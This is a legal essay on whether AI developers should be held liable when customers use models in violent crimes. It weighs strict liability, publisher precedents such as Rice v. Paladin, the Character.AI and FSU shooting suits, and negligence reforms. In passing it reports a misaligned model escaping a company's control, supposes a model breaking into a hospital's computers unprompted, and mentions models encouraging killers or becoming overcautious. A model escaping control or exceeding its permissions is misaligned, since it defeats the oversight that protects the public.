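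An attack that killed thirty people would fall below the bill's threshold for deaths, so the victims might have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place. The thresholds also depart from the rule for explosives, under which a blasting firm is strictly liable for even one damaged roof because blasting is abnormally dangerous regardless of how much harm results. The bill treats AI development as ultrahazardous only when the resulting harm is large enough.

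*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers an AI agent that plans a crime and hires people online to carry out parts of it. Those people may not know what they are helping with, and software cannot have criminal intent, so there may be nobody to convict. Among other reforms, Krook proposes strict liability criminal offenses that would hold developers responsible for public harm and systemic risks. However, a conviction would punish a company without necessarily compensating anyone. In the invented case, there is also somebody to convict, since the man who planned the killings is plainly guilty.

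### Sellers, keepers and common usage

The main doctrinal obstacle to this view is that courts seldom apply strict liability to someone who merely sells a dangerous thing. In July 1982, an inmate escaping from an Oregon jail shot Irving Burkett in the head with a handgun small enough to wear on a belt buckle, permanently injuring him. Burkett and others sued two companies that had allegedly made or marketed the gun. After a federal judge dismissed their negligence and products liability claims, they alleged that designing, making and marketing such a gun was abnormally dangerous, citing all six factors. The judge asked Oregon's highest court whether state law allowed the claim.

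In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court declined to impose strict liability for selling a handgun. Oregon courts had imposed it for blasting, storing natural gas, burning fields and spraying herbicide from the air. Those activities were dangerous in themselves, whereas selling a non-defective handgun became dangerous only through what someone later did with it. The court quoted a federal judge, John Minor Wisdom, who had contrasted marketing handguns with storing dynamite in a city. Because it rejected the claim on this ground, the court did not need to decide whether the shooting was a superseding cause.

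Ramakrishnan reports that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to sellers and distributors. Comment g to section 20 of the Third Restatement makes the same point about guns, attributing the danger to their improper use. But sellers can still be strictly liable for damage caused by their own handling of a product. Henson cites an Arkansas decision holding that pumping propane from a truck into a storage tank was abnormally dangerous. By the same reasoning, a dynamite dealer would be strictly liable if his warehouse exploded, but not if a customer used his dynamite to commit murder.

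Providers can also invoke the bar on strict liability for activities in common usage, but the strength of this defense depends on how a court describes the activity. Many people use AI models, but few companies train frontier ones. The explosives cases favor the narrower description. As the Supreme Court of Alaska noted, the Second Restatement's commentary treats making, storing and using high explosives as uncommon because relatively few people do it, even though many construction projects depend on it.

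Ramakrishnan expects more developers, including some outside the United States, to build models with highly dangerous abilities, which would make it harder to call developing such models uncommon. But even a few dozen developers would be a small group by the standard for explosives. The defense would become much stronger if ordinary businesses routinely ran such models on their own machines.

### Is a developer that keeps its model a keeper?

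A developer that trains a powerful model and stores the weights without releasing anything has made no sale, so *Burkett* does not directly protect it. If thieves copy the weights and use them in an attack, the facts resemble *Yukon Equipment*. In both, a company kept something dangerous for its own business, knowing that others wanted to steal it, and strangers were harmed when they did. Ramakrishnan lists poor protection of weights against insiders, outside attackers and hostile states as one way developers create risks of misuse.

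The resemblance is limited because stored explosives can destroy a neighborhood without being moved, while weights on a server injure nobody until someone runs the model and, in most attacks, acts on its answers. In this respect, weights are more like a gun in a locked cabinet. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2013 North Carolina decision under which a person who possesses a lawful but dangerous object is not automatically liable when somebody else takes it and commits a crime. Victims could reply that theft followed by misuse is exactly the risk that insecure storage creates. That reply is persuasive on foreseeability, but the danger still lies in what the thief does next. A developer whose weights are stolen is therefore more like someone who stores dangerous goods than someone who sells them, but the goods are more like guns than dynamite. Victims might do better to claim that the developer was negligent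 about security.

Strict liability would matter most where good security had failed. Weil concedes that AI companies may be unable to stop hacking by national governments, and suggests some regulation together with direct government help on security. This concession supports the victims on one of the six factors, because reasonable care cannot eliminate such a risk. But where no defense exists, liability could only encourage a company to keep fewer copies of the model or not to train it.

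A developer has a weaker case against strict liability when it runs a model internally, because it is then the user as well. Ramakrishnan describes companies using their most powerful models internally to speed up AI research and test other models, and notes that a misaligned model has already escaped from one company and caused trouble outside. If such a model breaks into a hospital's computers without being instructed to, there is no customer or thief to blame, and Weil's tiger is a good comparison. A court would still have to find that running the model was abnormally dangerous and uncommon.

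The hosted model in the invented case is harder to classify because the provider keeps the model and runs it for a customer. The customer's victims could compare the provider to a blasting contractor who works to a client's order and never hands over the dynamite. The comparison is fair if the model carries out the harmful act, for instance by attacking a computer system on the customer's instructions. It is much weaker if the model only answers questions and the customer then does the killing, because running the model did not itself injure anyone. The reasoning in *Burkett* would then favor the provider, even though it kept possession of the model. The developer of an open-weight model resembles the merchant and has an even easier argument.

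### Whether strict liability would be good policy

A legislature could remove all these obstacles, but Ramakrishnan would still object. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. It seems implausible that the developer should be liable merely because the model taught well. Advocates can avoid this result by limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan agrees that designing new pathogens would qualify and sending email efficiently would not.

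Ramakrishnan worries about intermediate abilities. A model that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself may well look abnormally dangerous. It is less clear whether a model that can find weaknesses in complex code, or only in simple code, should count as abnormally dangerous, since programmers need the same skills to repair software. Ramakrishnan argues that courts could separate these abilities only by judging how much risk each one adds, which negligence already requires. The objection is weaker against the Future of Life Institute bill, which relies mainly on the amount of computing and harm, so a court applying it would seldom need to rank a model's abilities.

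Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability charges a developer for all the harm it causes, although the developer collects only part of the benefit. Suppose that answering one kind of scientific question is worth $100 to the public on average, that the provider earns $1 per answer, and that the expected harm from occasional misuse is $5. The public gains from the answer, but a strictly liable provider loses $4 on average and will refuse. Under negligence, the provider can answer without being liable for misuse, as long as courts would agree that answering was reasonable. Ramakrishnan's own example is a model that becomes too cautious about safe doses of a common medicine because its developer must pay whenever someone uses the information for self-harm.

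Weil replies that government should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of letting developers impose their risks on other people. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, had already argued in a 2018 article, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that strict liability combined with subsidies is in principle the right response to an activity that benefits outsiders. He also thinks strict liability should not be confined to uncommon activities, so he would reject the common-usage bar.

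Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy does not affect whether a provider gives one particular kind of answer. In the example, a provider with a billion-dollar grant still loses $4 every time it answers the question. Only a payment of more than $4 tied to that kind of answer would change its choice, and no government is likely to run such a scheme for everything a general-purpose model can do. This is a good objection to the subsidy proposal, but the example assumes that the $5 of harm is fixed. If cheap monitoring could reduce the harm to 50 cents, a strictly liable provider would install it and answer the question. Weil expects liability to work mostly this way wherever developers can reduce risk without giving up much of the benefit.

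Ramakrishnan gives another reason why the spread of similar models makes strict liability less attractive. Once many models can help attackers break into software, releasing one more may help the people repairing that software more than the attackers, who already have other tools. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks without crediting it for the repairs. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how AI will affect the balance between attack and defense.

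Strict liability already partly accounts for rival models, because victims must still prove factual cause, which is harder when the same help was available elsewhere. How much a capability helps defenders depends on the subject. A software owner can use a report of a weakness to fix it, but few people have a lawful use for a detailed plan to attack a crowd. Biology is less clear-cut, since a vaccine researcher may need some of the knowledge that someone planning to spread a disease would want.

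## The view that AI providers are like publishers of instruction manuals

The man in the invented case got text from his AI provider, not a material like fertilizer or dynamite. Courts have decided many suits over deaths that followed something a person read or watched. Publishers usually won, partly because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and the press from some damages awards as well as from censorship. An AI provider would therefore like a judge to see it as a publisher. Victims can accept that comparison and cite the main exception, a case against a publisher whose manual a contract killer had followed.

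### Rice v. Paladin Enterprises

On March 3, 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry because he wanted the roughly $2 million that Trevor had received in a settlement for injuries that left him paralyzed. Perry owned a copy of *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a 130-page book that told readers how to find clients, kill people and avoid arrest. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) describes Perry as a street preacher who had never killed anyone before, and says he followed at least 20 of the book's instructions.

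The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment barred the suit whatever the facts were, so it stipulated (formally accepted for the purpose of its motion) that its marketing was meant to attract and assist criminals, that it both intended and knew that criminals would use its books to plan and carry out murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry in these murders. It kept the right to dispute all of this at a trial.

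In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, the trial judge, Williams, ruled for Paladin. He at first believed that Maryland had no civil claim for aiding and abetting. After the parties corrected him the next day, he concluded that no court had applied the claim to facts like these. He also thought that *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, protected the book.

In *Brandenburg*, the Supreme Court overturned Ohio's conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. This test protects most speech that recommends violence at some indefinite time. It would also protect nearly every manual, because a reader has to prepare before following the instructions.

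Writing for a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, Luttig (1997) reversed Williams's decision. He read *Brandenburg* as protecting advocacy, such as an argument that violence against the state is justified, but not the teaching of criminal techniques. Other appeals courts had already denied First Amendment protection to a publisher that mailed out instructions for making illegal drugs, and to speakers who showed audiences how to file false tax returns. The Ninth Circuit, which decided the drug case, had also denied protection to people who distributed a computer program for recording bets, because the program was too closely tied to illegal gambling. Luttig thought *Hit Man* so comprehensive that it was as if the instructor were "literally present with the would-be murderer".

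He sent the case back for trial. In April 1998 the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, a decision that set no national precedent (Los Angeles Times, 1998). Paladin settled the following year for what McHugh calls undisclosed millions, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

### How much rested on Paladin's admissions

Luttig held that the First Amendment provides no defense, at least when a defendant has the specific purpose of assisting a crime and does more than advocate it in the abstract. He accepted that the Constitution might forbid liability when a publisher merely foresaw, or even knew, that someone could misuse its information, because otherwise people who write for large and varied audiences might face an intolerable risk of lawsuits. He did not need to decide how much intent the Constitution requires, because Paladin had stipulated to enough intent to satisfy any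 test.

No AI provider would make such a concession. Paladin tried to take it back, telling Williams that it had "intended" criminal use only in the sense that it knew some of its readers would be criminals. Luttig held the company to its original words. But Paladin's revised position is roughly that of a frontier AI provider, which knows that a few of its many customers are criminals and would prefer that they were not. By Luttig's account, the First Amendment might protect a speaker in that position.

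Luttig added that a jury could find the necessary intent even without the stipulations, on four grounds that were sufficient together, though perhaps not separately. First, the book's stated purpose was to give instruction in murder. Second, it glamorized killing and encouraged hesitant readers to go ahead. Third, Paladin advertised it in terms likely to attract criminals, and sold it mostly through a mail-order catalog that readers had to request. Fourth, Luttig could see no genuine use for the book except murder. He gave little weight to Paladin's suggestions that it entertained law-abiding readers or taught the police what to expect.

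A mainstream provider is nothing like this. Its model has countless lawful uses, its terms of service forbid crime, and it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Only the encouragement ground has an obvious parallel, since a model might urge on someone who was having doubts. But Luttig treated the book's tone as evidence of what Paladin wanted, and Paladin had chosen to publish that text. An AI provider has not seen its model's replies before the model produces them. If the model encouraged a killer, that would suggest the safeguards had failed, which is better evidence of carelessness than of purpose.

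The closest AI counterpart to Paladin would be a company that removed a model's safeguards and advertised the modified model to criminals. Luttig cited a Supreme Court decision that let jurors infer a drug distributor's criminal intent from its marketing, and jurors could draw the same inference about such a company.

Another passage in the opinion could help the victims of a mainstream provider's customer. Luttig reasoned that a jury could treat Paladin as if it had delivered the book to a specific person it knew was interested in murder. Paladin had effectively conceded that it could be liable on such a finding. A hosted model answers one customer at a time. If the provider's staff had read the customer's plans and left his account open, his victims could argue that the company had knowingly instructed a would-be murderer. They would still need a court to accept that knowledge is enough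 without purpose, a question Luttig left undecided.

### Publishers that won

Media companies including ABC and NBC had supported Paladin because they feared suits over films, crime novels and military manuals. The Los Angeles Times reported that the families' lawyer thought these fears were exaggerated, since Perry had used a detailed instruction manual and had not copied a crime from a novel. Earlier decisions had given ordinary publishers a good deal of protection.

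In *Herceg v. Hustler*, decided by the Fifth Circuit in 1987, a magazine article had described a potentially fatal practice and repeatedly warned readers against trying it. A 14-year-old boy apparently tried it and died. A jury awarded damages for incitement to his mother and to a friend who had found him. The appeals court threw out the award because it could not read an article full of warnings as urging anyone to act at once. It added that carelessness alone cannot support liability for incitement.

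In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Ninth Circuit, 1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick and eat wild mushrooms, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The court held that products liability covers tangible things, not the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate. It worried that authors would hesitate to write about anything risky if readers could sue over mistakes.

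An AI provider would welcome both rulings, but parts of *Winter* could count against it. The court contrasted the mushroom book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A model that works out an answer on request is easier to describe as a tool than a field guide is. Putnam also neither wrote nor edited the book, whereas an AI provider builds the system that composes the text.

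The complaint would also differ. The mushroom book's errors injured its readers, whereas a killer's victims would object that the model gave the killer accurate answers. Even a court that called the model a product could find it defective only by deciding that accurate help to the wrong person can be a defect. *Arcadian* weighs somewhat against that, because Roth refused to call fertilizer defective when it worked as fertilizer.

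### Speech that helps criminals without meaning to

*Brandenburg* covers advocacy and *Rice* covers deliberate assistance, but neither gives a clear rule for information that helps a criminal when the speaker did not intend to encourage or assist crime. The constitutional law scholar Eugene Volokh examined this problem in "Crime-Facilitating Speech" (*Stanford Law Review*, 2005). Most such speech is dual-use. A chemistry textbook or a news story about a faulty lock may help a bomber or a burglar, but it also informs many people who will do nothing wrong.

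Volokh would protect crime-facilitating speech with three exceptions. A court could punish a speaker who told one person, or a small group, something he knew they were likely to use for a crime. It could also punish speech that has almost no lawful value, and speech that might cause harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if the information also had lawful uses. He is wary of tests that depend on a publisher's purpose, partly because two people may publish the same text for different reasons and a jury may misjudge those reasons.

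*Hit Man* arguably falls into the exception for speech with almost no lawful value. A general-purpose model does not, although some of its answers might. A private conversation with a model resembles telling one person something, but the exception for speech to one person also requires the speaker to know what the listener is likely to do. The exception for extraordinary harm would matter if the man had used the model to develop a contagious weapon, but it would not cover help with a shooting.

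Congress drew a related line in 1999, when it passed 18 U.S.C. 842(p). The statute covers teaching someone how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. Either act is a crime if the speaker intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or gives it to a particular person knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime. Someone who posts bomb-making instructions online only out of curiosity does not violate the statute, even if he realizes that some reader may misuse them.

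Selling access to a general-purpose model would not violate either part. The part about a known recipient requires the provider itself to know what the recipient plans. Even if a customer tells the model exactly what he is planning in a single exchange, it is far from obvious that a company knows something that only its software has processed. The statute is also of limited use to victims, because it is a criminal law that does not give them a right to sue, and it does not cover instruction about ordinary handguns. Its main use to them would be in a constitutional argument, because Congress evidently thought that knowing one person's plans was enough to make teaching him a crime.

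Luttig mentions some judicial support for this. In 1972 the Fifth Circuit upheld an older ban on teaching people to make explosive devices, after interpreting it to cover only people who intended or knew that the information would further a civil disorder.

### Whether a model's output is anyone's speech

These rules all assume that there is a speaker. In "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when an AI model generates text. He argues that the model has no such rights, and that its developer has not chosen to convey any particular message, since the same model will produce arguments for either side of almost any question. *Hit Man*, by contrast, had a human author, and Paladin had decided to sell what that author wrote.

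In a brief supporting Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, Volokh argued that the First Amendment protects a right to receive information as well as a right to share it. He pointed McHugh to a 1965 Supreme Court decision in favor of Corliss Lamont, whose foreign mail the postal service had held back as communist propaganda. On this view, it hardly matters that no human wrote a chatbot's text, because lawful users lose access to it if the threat of damages makes a provider withhold it. Salib accepts that restricting output can burden users, but he thinks their interest in receiving it deserves less protection than a human speaker's interest in speaking.

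The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued an early ruling on the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the case in which Volokh filed his brief. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had become deeply attached to chatbots that played *Game of Thrones* characters, and he took his own life moments after a last exchange with one. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

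The judge, Anne Conway, agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared it to a beer vendor that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men the vendor could not serve. But the users would have that right only if the chatbot's output was protected speech, which she was not prepared to hold at this stage of the case. The company had likened its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media. Conway replied that the question was how they were similar, not whether they were, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

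She relied on a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett reasoned that when people write an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. Barrett was less sure that this holds when a company uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what counts as hateful.

The judge refused to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds but left Character.AI free to raise the argument again, so McHugh overstates the order in writing that the judge rejected the defense. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argued that a higher court should consider the issue. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle this and other suits, so no appeals court ruled on the free-speech question.

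Other courts give only indirect guidance. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts Conway's order with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 decision in which a Georgia state judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT. That judge held OpenAI to the same standards of fault that protect human speakers in defamation cases. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Defense Distributed, which had posted computer code for 3D-printed guns. McHugh reports that the court rejected blanket protection for code merely because it is speech, but left open the possibility that some gun code could be protected. Future courts may similarly examine what each output does, and give a model's essay on the history of terrorism more protection than a file that produces a weapon part.

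Whether the output counts as speech matters most for a provider that was careless but did not intend to help a killer. If it is speech, victims might need to prove something close to criminal purpose, given Luttig's doubts about liability for mere foreseeability. If it is not speech, ordinary tort law applies without that requirement. In *Rice*, for example, Luttig suggested that civil aiding and abetting under Maryland law may require only that the crime be a natural consequence of the defendant's conduct. A provider that shared Paladin's purpose would gain little from calling the output speech, because such speech is unprotected under *Rice*.

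Section 230 is a separate but weaker defense here. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as its provider. That probably includes a company whose model composes its own answers, though the company has a better argument when the model reproduces a web page. A company that defends the output as its own protected speech also can't easily argue that someone else provided it.

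### Defects in the app and ideas in the text

*Garcia* also addressed whether such a system is a product, a question most states have left open. Courts generally refuse to apply products liability to words and ideas. The order cites *James v. Meow Media*, a 2002 case in which the plaintiffs blamed the ideas in video games, films and internet material for the killings in a school shooting. The Sixth Circuit held that those ideas were not products. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product after a driver, allegedly distracted by it, hit someone. The alleged defect was in the app itself, not in any idea it expressed.

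Conway applied the same distinction. She treated the Character.AI app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms. These design choices could support a products liability claim even though the harm occurred through conversations.

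Victims in the invented case could use this distinction to avoid *Winter* by focusing mainly on missing identity checks or an alarm that never went off, rather than on what the model told the man. The distinction is hard to maintain, though. A model's willingness to answer a dangerous question results from how its developer trained it, which sounds like design, but it is visible only in the text of the answer. Conway treated the chatbots' humanlike mannerisms as design, although those mannerisms also consisted of words.

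The judge in *Garcia* also let a claim against Google go ahead. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Substantial participation is an exception to the rule about raw materials, and Roth mentioned it when she applied that rule to protect the fertilizer makers. *Garcia* therefore suggests that a company that supplies a model for someone else's app may be unable to rely on the rule if it helped build the finished service.

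### The Florida State University suits

The comparison is now before federal judges in a lawsuit over a mass shooting. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026. Ikner had already pleaded not guilty to murder.

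Joshi alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT to help plan the attack and asked it when the area around the student union was busiest. Her complaint says that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT so that someone would learn that police might need to investigate. According to the complaint, as quoted by Orlando Weekly, his conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning to harm others. The complaint says that ChatGPT either failed to make the connection or was never properly designed to recognize the threat.

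More suits followed. Madison Askins and Elizabeth Mall sued in July, alleging that ChatGPT actively assisted and encouraged the shooting. In August another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation, and the state filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Rinkerman (2026), a lawyer's article on chatbot liability, calls this the first such suit by a state.

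In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the shooting. These arguments closely resemble the ones that succeeded in *Gaines-Tabb*. OpenAI evidently raised a First Amendment defense as well, because Joshi responded in October that the amendment did not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The motion still appeared to be undecided in early December 2026.

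*Rice* would be an awkward precedent for Joshi. In a news release she accused OpenAI of knowing that this would happen and putting profits over safety. If she is right, OpenAI knew of a general danger and was indifferent to it, but that doesn't show that it wanted to help murderers. The alleged question about busy times is also very different from a chapter of *Hit Man*. Anyone who works on a campus could answer it, and a student might ask it to avoid a line for lunch. It seems sinister only when read with the rest of Ikner's conversations, and a publisher never sees a comparable record of a reader's thinking.

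Her complaint fits *Garcia* better, because it is about a missing safety feature more than the content of any answer. *Garcia* also supports her argument that OpenAI owed a duty. Florida's highest court has held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others. Conway found that Garcia had met this standard by alleging that the defendants knew of the app's dangers, released it anyway and were in a position to control the risk. OpenAI claims that it could not have known Ikner's plan, but this does not fully answer a rule based on general risk. Russell required much more to impose a duty on ICI.

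But *Garcia* does not bind the judge in Tallahassee, who sits in a different federal district. It also involved a user who died by suicide, while Joshi has to hold OpenAI liable for another person's crime, and Florida courts are usually more reluctant to recognize a duty when someone else committed the harm. A plaintiff with evidence that employees had noticed the danger would have a stronger case, as in the suits over the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

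### Where the manual fits better than the chemical, and where it fits worse

Like a model, a manual can give its reader skill, which fertilizer can't. The Tenth Circuit argued that few people were capable of the Oklahoma City bombing. Paladin could hardly have made a similar argument, since it sold a book that promised to train beginners. A manual can also encourage its reader, as *Hit Man* did, and so can a model.

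If courts treat a provider like the publisher of a manual, they also have to consider everyone else who wants the information. Farmers may pay a little more for much the same product when a fertilizer maker has to treat it with an additive, but a provider that has to pay damages whenever an accurate answer helps a criminal may stop answering students and doctors who ask similar questions. Courts took this loss of information seriously in the publisher cases, while the fertilizer cases offer no way to weigh it.

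In purpose, however, a general-purpose AI model is much more like a dual-use chemical than like *Hit Man*. Luttig thought the manual had no genuine use except murder, whereas a model, like fertilizer, has mostly lawful customers and uses. Paladin could also read the manual's fixed text before selling it. A provider cannot read its model's answers in advance, so it has a better excuse than Paladin for any one of them. But it can sometimes read them afterward and stop the next one, which Paladin could not do once a book was in the mail. McHugh makes a related point when she calls *Hit Man* an inert object that could not adapt itself to a reader.

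The two analogies give similar answers in extreme cases. Luttig quoted the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, who wrote that the law need not distinguish between selling a bomb to terrorists and publishing a manual that teaches terrorists to build one. A merchant who sold a chemical to help a bomber would fare no better than Paladin, and a publisher without that purpose will usually win, as the fertilizer makers did. Neither analogy offers much guidance on a provider that did not want to help but had good reason to suspect a particular customer.

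## The view that ordinary negligence should apply without either analogy

When a provider had good reason to suspect a customer, the jury in a negligence suit could decide whether the company took reasonable care, without comparing it to a fertilizer maker or a publisher. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should build the law of AI injuries mainly on that question. He argues more against other legal regimes than against particular analogies, but his article is relevant to both analogies because he thinks AI models do too many different things for any specialized body of law to fit them.

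Negligence also needs no new statute. Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional describes tort liability as always present in the background unless a law provides otherwise. Ramakrishnan may have some influence over how judges apply negligence, because he and Mark Geistfeld of New York University are reporters, the scholars who do the drafting, for the American Law Institute's project on AI.

### Speakers, tools and agents

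Ramakrishnan uses "foundation model" to mean the general-purpose models behind frontier AI systems. Such a model can function as a speaker when it answers a medical question, a tool when a programmer uses it to check code, and an agent when it pursues a goal on a user's behalf. The man in the invented case could use one subscription in all three ways.

The older publisher cases suit a model treated as a speaker, and the older product cases, including those about fertilizer, suit one treated as a tool. Treating the model as an agent suggests vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong, as an employer is when its delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist. Several scholars want developers to be liable for their models in this way.

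Ramakrishnan objects that vicarious liability would make courts ask whether the model behaved reasonably, when they should ask whether the company did. He imagines a user who gets instructions for a chemical weapon by pretending she wants to defend against one. The model may have checked her story as carefully as a reasonable person would, but he thinks the developer should still be liable if it failed to install reasonable monitoring that would have caught her.

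Vicarious liability could also favor a less effective precaution. A developer might train its model to refuse when it detects bad intent, or it might verify customers' identities before giving them a version that answers freely. A developer that must pay for its model's negligence has some reason to choose refusal training, even if identity checks would prevent more misuse.

Products liability covers only things that someone sells or commercially distributes. Suppose an employee steals a model that the company has never released and uses it to kill many people. The victims have no products claim, but they can still argue that the company stored the model carelessly. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's highest court held that whoever possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill. That precedent is much better for victims than the fertilizer cases,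 but it is narrow, since anthrax is deadly in itself and the defendant had never meant it to leave its possession.

Ramakrishnan also thinks products liability pays too much attention to customers. In *Gaines-Tabb*, the Tenth Circuit rejected the defect claim because the fertilizer was as safe as a farmer would expect. He calls this kind of reasoning "malformed" because the people suing were the bomb's victims, and their reasonable expectations were the ones that mattered. He warns that focusing on customers can also weaken a negligence claim in the same lawsuit, as he says it has in gun cases, even though the duty of care is not limited to customers. His criticism applies to only part of *Gaines-Tabb*, because the court rejected the negligence claims for lack of proximate cause, which did not depend on farmers' expectations.

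Applying ordinary negligence also leaves the free-speech defense unresolved. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that wrongly tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. The model may have invented the answer or taken it from a database that the developer attached. He accepts that the First Amendment might protect the developer, and argues only that the result should not depend on the answer's source.

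### A duty based on crimes and intentional torts

The general duty of care covers physical injury and property damage, but it seldom covers emotional distress or purely financial loss. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that cheats a stranger out of her savings. A human who cheated her this way would have committed fraud, but the model is not a legal person. Under current doctrine, its developer had no duty to protect her from purely financial loss, so nobody has to pay her. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes."

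His first proposed change would fill them. Developers would have a duty to take reasonable care against releasing models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. This is still negligence, because a developer that took reasonable care would not be liable. He argues that many developers have already promised governments to guard against such behavior, and that developers are closely connected to the behavior because they made the models and shaped their tendencies. He also cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let an outsider sue an investment bank for negligent supervision after he was defrauded by an employee who the bank had reason to know might commit fraud.

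This change would do little for the victims of a mass killing, because the existing duty already covers death and physical injury. It would also do nothing for a shop that lost a week's trade after the attack, at least if a person carried out the attack and the model only answered their questions.

### The malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan's second change would make carelessness easier to prove. Normally a plaintiff has to show what the company did carelessly, which means obtaining its internal records and paying experts to interpret them. Under his malfunction rule, a plaintiff who shows that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find for her, but would not have to. He also describes a stronger version, under which the company would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

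The rule extends an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, even if nobody can say how. Products liability has a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction. Courts could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, whether it violated a clear public expectation of safety, or whether it departed from the developer's specific intentions. They could also leave the term undefined at first, as early courts largely did with "defect".

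His main examples are a model that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is conspiring to kill him, leading him to kill her. The second resembles allegations in a pending suit against OpenAI and shows that the rule could help some victims of a customer's attack. In the invented case, the victims would have a good argument if the model had urged the man on. If he had announced his plan and the model had helped anyway, they could argue that a human helper would have been an accomplice. But if he had hidden his purpose and received an accurate answer to what looked like a student's question, it would be hard to say anything malfunctioned. The victims would then need ordinary evidence of carelessness, such as a missing safeguard.

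The rule also removes only one element from what the victims must prove. They would still have to establish a duty and show that the provider's carelessness caused the deaths.

### What he claims about misuse

Both proposals deal mainly with models that misbehave. Ramakrishnan takes a less definite position on customers who misuse a model. He rejects strict liability, partly because it would discourage developers from offering useful abilities. He also calls "doctrinally and normatively indefensible" the view, which he associates with Andrew Ng, that the developer of a general-purpose model should never be liable for misuse. He leaves the exact scope of liability between these positions open, and says that courts may often need to limit the duty of care or tailor it to the context.

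Two of his examples suggest where the limits might fall. In the first, a programmer teaches a young man to code, and he uses the skill to commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks she should perhaps face a trial if she had strong and particular reason to expect this, but that such suits should be rare. This condition is much like the specific warning Russell required in *Gaines-Tabb*. In the second, a developer lends a dangerous unreleased model to an outside testing firm without properly checking the firm, and a criminal working there steals it. The developer could be liable in negligence for failing to check, even though it had no specific warning.

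He also cites section 449 of the Second Restatement, which bears directly on the defense that the killer's crime was a superseding cause. Under that section, a defendant whose conduct was careless because a crime was likely remains liable when the crime occurs. Safeguards on a model are there largely to stop criminals, so it would be odd to excuse a provider for leaving them out because a criminal succeeded. ICI could answer that a bombing was too unlikely to make its conduct careless. A provider whose own tests had shown that its model could help an attacker would have more trouble making that argument.

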